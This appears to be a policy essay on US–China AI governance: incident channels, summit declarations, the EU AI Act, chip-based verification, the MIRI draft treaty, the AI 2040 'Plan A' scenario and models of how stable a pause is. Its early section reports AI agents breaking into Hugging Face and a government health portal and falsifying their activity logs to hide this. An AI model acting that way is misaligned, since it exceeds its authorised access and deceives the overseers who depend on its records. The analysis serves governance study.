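A shared safety norm could give rival states the same threshold for concern. Suppose American law made developers report every AI agent that escaped its test environment, while Chinese law required a report only if the agent caused damage. An American official who heard of no escapes in China couldn't tell whether none had happened or developers simply hadn't been required to report them. If both countries used the same threshold, the absence of reports would give the official some evidence that no incident had met it.

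A norm could also help a state tell an accident from an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents involved friendly countries. If a Chinese company's agent shut down American hospitals, officials in Washington might have only hours to decide whether China had done it on purpose.

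If a Chinese developer's AI agent attacked another state by accident, a message from Beijing saying so would not be enough to prove it, since a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Two states could agree beforehand what evidence should come with a warning, such as the agent's activity logs and proof that the developer had shut it down. But even an honest developer could hand over misleading logs, because the agent may have falsified them. The Hugging Face agents did this to try to hide what they were doing.

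Warnings also have to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear command briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was no threat.

A shared norm could also let a developer spend an extra month on testing without falling behind, because its rivals would have to do the same. American law can require this testing of American companies, but not of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

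### Four kinds of agreement

A binding limit is a law or treaty that requires or forbids something and has consequences for anyone who breaks it. A voluntary commitment is a specific promise that its maker can withdraw. A channel for talking sets out who contacts whom and about what. A statement of principle records a shared belief without specifying what anyone must do about it.

A communication channel between states could stop an accident from starting a war without making any AI system safer. To reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, states need a binding limit or a commitment that rivals firmly expect each other to keep.

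| Arrangement | Kind | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Statement of principle | United States and China |
| AI incident channel and dialogue (September 2026) | Channel for talking | United States and China |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Statement of principle, announced only by the American side | United States and China |
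| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Statement of principle | 28 countries and the European Union |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Voluntary commitment | 16 companies at first |
| Scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Channel for talking | United Nations members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed channel that might later set rules | China and any countries that join |
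| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law, but with no cap on capability | Companies that offer AI in the European Union |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary commitment | Six American companies |

### Washington and Beijing, from Geneva to the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought that Chinese officials saw any American proposal for restrictions as a trap, and that they worried less about losing control of advanced AI because China was concentrating on applications. If suspicion was the main obstacle, an offer to limit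 American developers too might have helped, but officials who think a danger is abstract may need to see it for themselves. The newspaper names only American officials, so its account may favour their side.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the agreed wording was narrower and would still allow AI to identify an incoming missile or recommend a response. Both governments had to give up little, because neither was known to want a machine to make the decision. Sullivan valued the agreement as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

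Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from general release. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. The model's demonstrated abilities seem to have achieved more than the arguments made in Geneva.

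But China may also have had a bargaining motive. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". A state that fears it will never catch up benefits from any limit on the leader. According to the newspaper, China has won concessions in earlier negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker party.

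Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* from Tsinghua University's CISS. China's commerce ministry announced that officials held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November.

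The governments described even this modest agreement differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US administration treated the November session as the first, although China had already counted one in September.

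China counts this way because it decided to place the dialogue within its trade consultations with Washington. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as leaders of the September session. Their rank gives the dialogue weight, but its place in the trade talks makes it easier for a dispute over tariffs or chips to interrupt it. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

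A communication channel only helps if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two governments partly addressed this problem by also agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News.

Bessent has suggested that the AI talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber or biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would go further than an incident channel, because governments that compare their tests might eventually agree on which results are alarming. But Bessent warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Chris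 McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). These standards differ because the first could cover choosing which drone image to examine next, while the second might let machines carry out small strikes alone.

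VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account is also vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of armed forces. Xi may have accepted Bessent's version in private, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more precise than it was.

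Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

The American and Chinese governments each have their own reason to keep people in charge, since neither wants a machine to start a war. But a commander who waits for approval may lose to an opponent whose weapons act immediately. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their adversaries. He warned that commanders without clear limits could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. The United States is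 also expanding its use of military AI. On 30 September its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

In Shenzhen, Trump attacked "globalist regulation", but Frudd reports that he afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He seems to oppose any outside authority over American companies while accepting agreements with Xi that cost those companies little. Bessent likewise said that human control over military operations had nothing to do with competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

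The scope of the incident channel remained unclear after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. The two governments confirmed another AI dialogue for 27 November, 聯合新聞網 reported. Neither appears to have announced whether it took place or what it produced.

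### Summits and the United Nations

The widest agreement on the dangers of frontier AI came from the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not require anyone to act on any particular model.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. But each company chose its own threshold, several missed the deadline for publishing a framework, and the agreement had no penalties. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its own promise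 to pause training, the other signatories had no formal way to object.

At the Seoul summit, twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common thresholds. China signed the Paris statement, which was mostly about broad access and sustainable development, while the United States and Britain refused. A country's signature on one of these statements therefore does not reliably show whether it would accept a limit.

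In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence about AI, along with a global dialogue in which governments can discuss it. The panel could help states agree on facts, but it cannot tell them what to do. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses, so the understanding that Bessent described falls outside their work. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

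China supports a central role for the UN but has also proposed a body of its own. At an Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, Xi said a World AI Cooperation Organization could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, Asia Times reports. An organisation built on such partnerships could influence AI use in many countries. But it could not limit the most capable systems unless the United States joined, and the US government rejects regulation by international bodies.

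### A European law with effects abroad

The EU AI Act is the strongest binding law on frontier AI that applies across several countries. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever that company is based. Developers of the most capable models must test those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

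A company that makes its model safer to meet European rules will probably sell the safer version elsewhere too, because training a separate model for Europe would be expensive. Caution also puts companies that compete in Europe at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals there face the same duties. But the law does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. It may also not cover models that a company uses only in its own research, including those that help build the next generation. A developer that finds the rules too strict can keep a model out of Europe and continue developing it.

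The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The usual estimate for a language model is six times its number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each piece of text) times the number of pieces of text it learned from. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones in late 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but an efficient developer can come close to the best models without automatically triggering the strictest rules.

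### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord's internal controls, outside audits and board reviews could catch different failures. An engineer can notice a fault in a model, an auditor can find that managers ignored it, and directors can order the managers to fix it.

But the companies hire their own auditors, and the accord sets no common level of risk at which development must stop. It also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it directly. A company that publicly claimed to follow it but didn't might break existing laws against misleading customers or investors, though those laws would punish the false claim without making the company's systems safer.

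The accord includes no Chinese developer. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made their own voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. Developers in both countries have promised different audiences that they will take precautions, and neither group can hold the other to its promises.

### What the missing limits leave to chance

Whether a government learns about an incident abroad depends first on whether the developer has to report it at home. Under the European code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, a developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Neither set of rules requires anyone to warn China. Paul Triolo, a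 consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would both first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to report to each other.

Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, which shows how hard it is to define the incidents that countries must report. A country must notify others if radiation crosses a border and could affect their safety, but its own officials first judge whether it could. Sweden had detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Victims of an attack by an AI agent may notice the damage just as quickly but be unable to tell who built the agent or whether anyone ordered it to attack.

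Governments also have reasons to stay silent, because a report can reveal a weakness that spies could exploit or a capability that a rival did not know about. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Experts quoted by VOA expect different incidents to trigger a notice. Triolo expects one when an agent gains unauthorised access to systems in the other country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that broke into a foreign bank's systems and left without damaging anything would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

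It is also uncertain whether one state's caution would make the other cautious. If Washington required three more months of testing, Beijing could match the rule, let Chinese developers use the time to catch up, or announce a similar rule and enforce it loosely. Even in a trust dilemma, a state pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Through an incident channel, each government would learn about some of the other's accidents, but little about whether the other would slow down.

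## Whether a limit on development could be checked and enforced

Even a state that prefers a joint limit on AI development to a race might gain most by secretly breaking the limit. A limit therefore holds only if the other side would probably discover a breach in time and then act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project needs ten months to gain a decisive lead. Inspectors who find it after three months give their government seven months to respond, but discovery after eleven months comes too late to prevent the lead.

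### What inspectors could see

Most proposals for checking a limit start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier developers need computing power, which outsiders can detect, suppliers can withhold and inspectors can count. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find them by their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

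Smaller sites are much harder to find. By a rough estimate, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed perform 10²⁴ calculations in about a month, nearly a third of what it took to train DeepSeek's V3. The chips would draw between one and two megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory, so inspectors would have to find them through sales records, informers or spying.

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so knowing where they are doesn't show how they are being used. But training normally requires chips to exchange far more data, so inspectors could hinder it by restricting the connections between them. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, it would need more than a day to send one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, and training takes many thousands of updates. A developer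 could get around part of this limit with methods that exchange updates less often, so the limit would slow forbidden training but might not stop it. Scher (2025) counts such limits among the more promising verification methods, but describes the whole field as young.

Inspectors could also record the data going in and out of a site, and have the developer repeat a random sample of its computations to show that the records are accurate. If they check 1 percent of all computations, they have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 forbidden ones. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that devices to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the site. Recording the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would be harder.

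Research is harder to check than chips, because a better algorithm fits on a memory stick. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and that few people can advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore watch for large experiments and interview the leading researchers. AI may soon do much of this research. That would help inspectors in one way, because automated researchers need chips, which inspectors can count, but it would also let a government avoid recruiting people who might reveal the work.

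A limit on training also becomes less useful once someone has trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that inspectors would then have to monitor not only how people train AI but also how they use it, including on any small cluster of chips that could run the model.

Rules on how weapons use AI would be harder to check than a limit on training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable methods for several kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. The understanding about human control of military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would face these obstacles. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and no army wants a rival to inspect its software.

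### When inspection exposes secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it helps the other side attack. If one state needs more transparency to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they can't agree, even though both would save money by disarming. Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains most of the history of arms control.

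One of their cases is Iraq, which destroyed nearly all its banned weapons within a few years of the 1991 Gulf War but kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors who could have confirmed this. Iraq's leaders had reason to fear the inspections, since American intelligence used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings.

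An inspector in an AI data centre could learn how to cut off its power, which models the armed forces use, how the developer trains them, and what customers ask them. Much of this information would also help a commercial rival.

States can sometimes avoid the need for inspections by limiting only what they can check from outside. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. A ban on very large data centres would need less intrusive checks than a ban on certain kinds of research, but it would leave more ways to advance AI.

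States can also limit inspectors to seeing what they need to see. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years. They could check what left through the gate but did not tour the production line. Recording devices at the edge of a data centre follow the same principle.

Cryptography could reduce the exposure further. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which a developer keeps its records and gives inspectors only a short code calculated from them. If the developer later changed the records, they would no longer match the code. Inspectors then choose a random sample, and the developer enters it into a secure computer that reveals only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the work was training. The inspectors never see the model or the customers' messages.

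These methods would protect a model's secrets better than the location of its data centre. That may be enough for the largest data centres, which rivals can already find by satellite. It would not satisfy a government with a secret military site, because the government would have to either reveal the site or break the agreement by leaving it out of its declaration.

### Two draft agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements that include detailed ways of checking or enforcing them. Two other proposals both rely on tracking chips but have very different aims. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*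 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to halt progress until there is a known way to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario that recommends building superintelligence more slowly. In its "Plan A", superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
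|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ calculations, and none above 10²² without approval | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 |
| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check | Publication of frontier research, and a ban on very rapid automated research |
| Chips | Governments find existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use | Governments move nearly all chips to sites that the other side can audit |
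| Decisions | A council led by the United States and China | Each country regulates its own companies and bargains with the others |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project | Each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal |

The MIRI limit is strict, at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations by the draft's estimate, but people could keep using existing models. Because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same number of calculations, the draft also restricts research and allows the threshold to change.

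Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China might last a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want nearly every country to join, under pressure if necessary. They admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

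Plan A begins with a deal between the American and Chinese governments in 2029. Companies keep developing stronger AI under a shared ceiling until 2035, when they stop at systems that outperform the best human experts. Researchers spend the next five years using these systems to work out how to control superintelligence. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance that governments adopt something like this at 5 to 20 percent. If they did, he thinks the risk of total catastrophe would still be about 15 percent.

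According to the interview's summary of the plan, about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. By its estimate, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new site. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

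That missing 1.5 percent would do more damage to the MIRI agreement than to Plan A. If the world had chips equal to 20 million H100s, a state that hid 1.5 percent of them would have the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁴ calculations in less than three hours. Under Plan A, a project using those hidden chips would compete with legal projects that have far more computing power and keep improving, whereas legal projects would not advance under the MIRI draft.

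The two plans also treat research in opposite ways. Plan A publishes it, which lets outsiders notice dangerous methods but also gives any secret project the same ideas. The MIRI draft restricts research to keep those ideas from secret projects, so inspectors have to police what scientists study. The draft's main limit is on the number of calculations, which inspectors can measure more easily than capability. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether models had crossed a capability threshold, even though they were cooperating.

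Plan A calls for finishing within a decade or two because the AI Futures Project doubts that any deal would last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. Alexander adds that with more time, a secret project could succeed, and better chips and algorithms could make dangerous AI possible on equipment too small to track.

### Whether Plan A is really a deal

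Plan A explains how each government would know what the other was doing, but not how they would settle a disagreement about it. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to build AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both sides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that states sign agreements to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, and would be unlikely to give a rival power over their economies without such rules. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and thought that even bargaining with full information would be better than the present situation.

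The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. In the scenario, China signs because it is falling behind and fears domination. In reality, China leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that a gap of several months in AI could be fatal. The author conceded that this would seriously weaken the argument, but replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That reply applies if the lead clearly changes hands, but not while both governments expect to win.

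A third complaint concerns privacy. If nearly all work passes through AI, and governments have physical access to nearly all AI traffic, they could read almost anything. Plan A exempts some consumer services from keeping records, but the critic sees nothing that would force either government to respect the exemption. The author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger exemption, and that the alternatives concentrate power more. Designs that reveal only agreed facts about a computation would also help protect privacy, if governments chose to use them.

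Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep the rule as power and leaders change. He also disputes the claim that the system requires no trust, since each side must trust the equipment, the inspectors, the people who settle disputes and the other side's first declaration of its chips. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet, and that its estimates of how fast a secret project could progress are best guesses that need more research.

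The deal would also create a danger even if everyone complied, because extra computing power would build up while it lasted. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose criticism appears in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, compares this computing power to dry tinder because developers could turn all of it to research at once if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo expects a broken deal to restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A proposes letting each side destroy what the other has added, through remote kill switches or by building new American data centres in a country such as Mongolia and new Chinese ones in a country such as Canada.

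### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models how this build-up affects a pause. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops producing new work to copy, the gap shrinks and copying helps less each month. The follower has to cover the last part mostly through its own research, so it takes 12 months, not six, to catch up.

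Now suppose both countries agree to pause for three years. Neither gains on the other, but both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, so after 24 months they have 16 times as much. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a follower that began to cheat then would do its own research four times as fast as at the start. It would catch the leader in 5.74 months.

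The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time. Gan gives each government these payoffs:

| Outcome | Value to a government |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and nobody responds in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors find a breach in time, the other side restarts development and both countries race, which gives the government that cheated a payoff of 1.0. If they don't, its payoff is 3.2. A government that expects a 32 percent chance of being caught can therefore expect an average payoff of about 2.5 from cheating, which is no more than it would get by complying.

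Inspectors must work faster to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent as the response window shrinks, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 is enough only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

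The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
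| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan's game stops applying at month 31.8 because a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, not because the pause has failed. A five-year pause would not have that protection until much later. Extending Gan's equations to five years, with monitoring at half the original price, suggests that the pause would be stable until about month 37 and then unstable for most of its final two years.

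These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan chose the price of monitoring and the values governments place on survival and control, and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of those values. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the speed of copying to match it. The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, the time available to answer a breach shrinks, so checks that were good enough in the first year may be too slow in the third.

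Gan's pause also begins earlier than Plan A's, with AI that automates machine learning engineering rather than systems beyond the best human experts. By the time its own pause begins, Plan A expects companies in several countries to have caught up with one another, so the figures for equal rivals may be more relevant. In those figures, the pause never holds if a six-month head start is decisive.

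The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to succeed, while Gan estimates a year or less, because they define success differently. Gan's follower only has to catch up with a leader that has paused, and most of its early progress comes from copying. Without copying, the formulas put the time needed at about 20 months. The secret project in Plan A has to reach a decisive advantage. Gan's model is also reassuring about that risk. If the follower cheated from the first day of the three-year pause and nobody responded, it would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The time the follower needs to catch up therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous by itself, for instance because a state could use it to disable its rival's defences.

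A pause that deters cheating on average can still be risky. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2 in Gan's units, more than three times what it gains from pausing. Governments might accept a high chance of missing a breach of a trade agreement, but probably not when they think their survival is at stake.

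Greater danger doesn't always make a pause easier to sustain either. In the main example, governments see a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race. If they believed the 80 percent that Gan's simulation gives, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after a breach, so its threat to restart would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. The pause could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

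Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the exposure of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman. Including it would increase the burden of monitoring, and if the total came to more than about 1.7 times what Gan assumes, the agreement could not begin. Inspection methods that protect secrets could therefore determine whether there is an agreement, as well as how long it lasts.

### Deterrence by sabotage

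A government could respond to a breach by attacking its rival's programme instead of restarting its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate them with AI, and that this threat should deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists, without any treaty. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference with training, and go as far as bombing data centres.

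The threat can deter only if rivals can detect a dangerous project before it succeeds, whether through spies, satellites or inspections. The project must also be vulnerable enough that an attack would delay it by more than a few weeks. And the attack must not lead to a general war, or nobody would believe the threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommend building data centres far from cities, explaining in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and separating projects that threaten other states from ordinary services for customers.

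Critics object that nobody would know when to attack. AI takes over AI research gradually, unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic did not lead anyone to attack it, and no government has said how much acceleration would prompt an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics later in 2025 that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, and that rivals can agree on clearer thresholds. An unclear threshold may make a leader more careful, but it could also lead the leader to provoke an attack unknowingly.

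Sabotage may not be enough to enforce a limit. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put much more money and many more people into a secret weapons programme. AI developers could keep copies of their models, spread training over several sites or build underground. Supporters of sabotage can answer that the chips and power supplies for a frontier project are expensive, concentrated and slow to replace, and that an attacker can strike more than once. That is true of today's largest data centres, but each attack would give the victim another reason to hide the next data centre it builds.

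Governments might not carry out a threat to attack a rival's data centres. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, and the Kennedy administration asked whether the Soviet Union might cooperate. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather accept a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb the next month. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when they made that decision, whereas a state attacking American or Chinese data centres today would face a nuclear-armed rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on less violent steps, especially cyberattacks, to make the threat believable. If those steps fail, a government still has to choose between a more violent attack and accepting its rival's progress, as Johnson did.

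Sabotage does have one advantage over Gan's threat to restart, because a successful attack on one project reduces the danger, while restarting a race adds to it. A government that greatly fears superintelligence therefore has more reason to sabotage than to race. The kill switches in Plan A would turn the threat of sabotage into an agreed procedure that is less likely to kill anyone, but they would also have the problem of the missing signal. The critic of Plan A points out that a government could also use them for reasons unrelated to AI risk, for example if it depended less on data centres than its rival did.

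The strategy also conflicts with other safety measures. Security that keeps out foreign spies would hide a project's progress from them, while weak security would also let criminals steal models. A developer could try to guard its models closely and leave its power supply exposed, but governments are unlikely to tell their own companies to remain easy to sabotage.

### Sharing the gains and going first

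Both draft agreements offer other countries something in return for restraint, which could discourage states that are behind from taking large risks. The MIRI draft mentions security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Plan A offers access to the resulting AI, data centres on members' territory and a share of the wealth. In Tan's model, sharing the prize makes states less eager to deploy first.

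Gan's model suggests a limit to how much the leader can concede to prolong a pause. By the paper's formulas, if the leader transfers 0.2 of its 2.5 payoff from a joint pause to the follower, the follower is less tempted to cheat, and the pause can hold until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. If the leader transfers 0.3, the pause can't begin, because the leader gains too little to justify the monitoring that would deter it from cheating. The first result also depends on Gan's assumption that a cheating leader would always need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If that time shrank as computing power grew, a transfer of 0.2 would end the pause at about month 2, compared with month 12.4 without the transfer.

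The kind of technology the leader shares matters as much as the amount. Under the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, the United States and its allies offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. An AI leader that gave away chips or model weights could run the same risk. If it offered only the use of its models, it could stop the service when a partner broke the rules, but the partner might also expect it to stop sharing once it had superintelligence. Data centres on the partner's territory would make the leader's promise to keep sharing more believable, because the partner could seize them.

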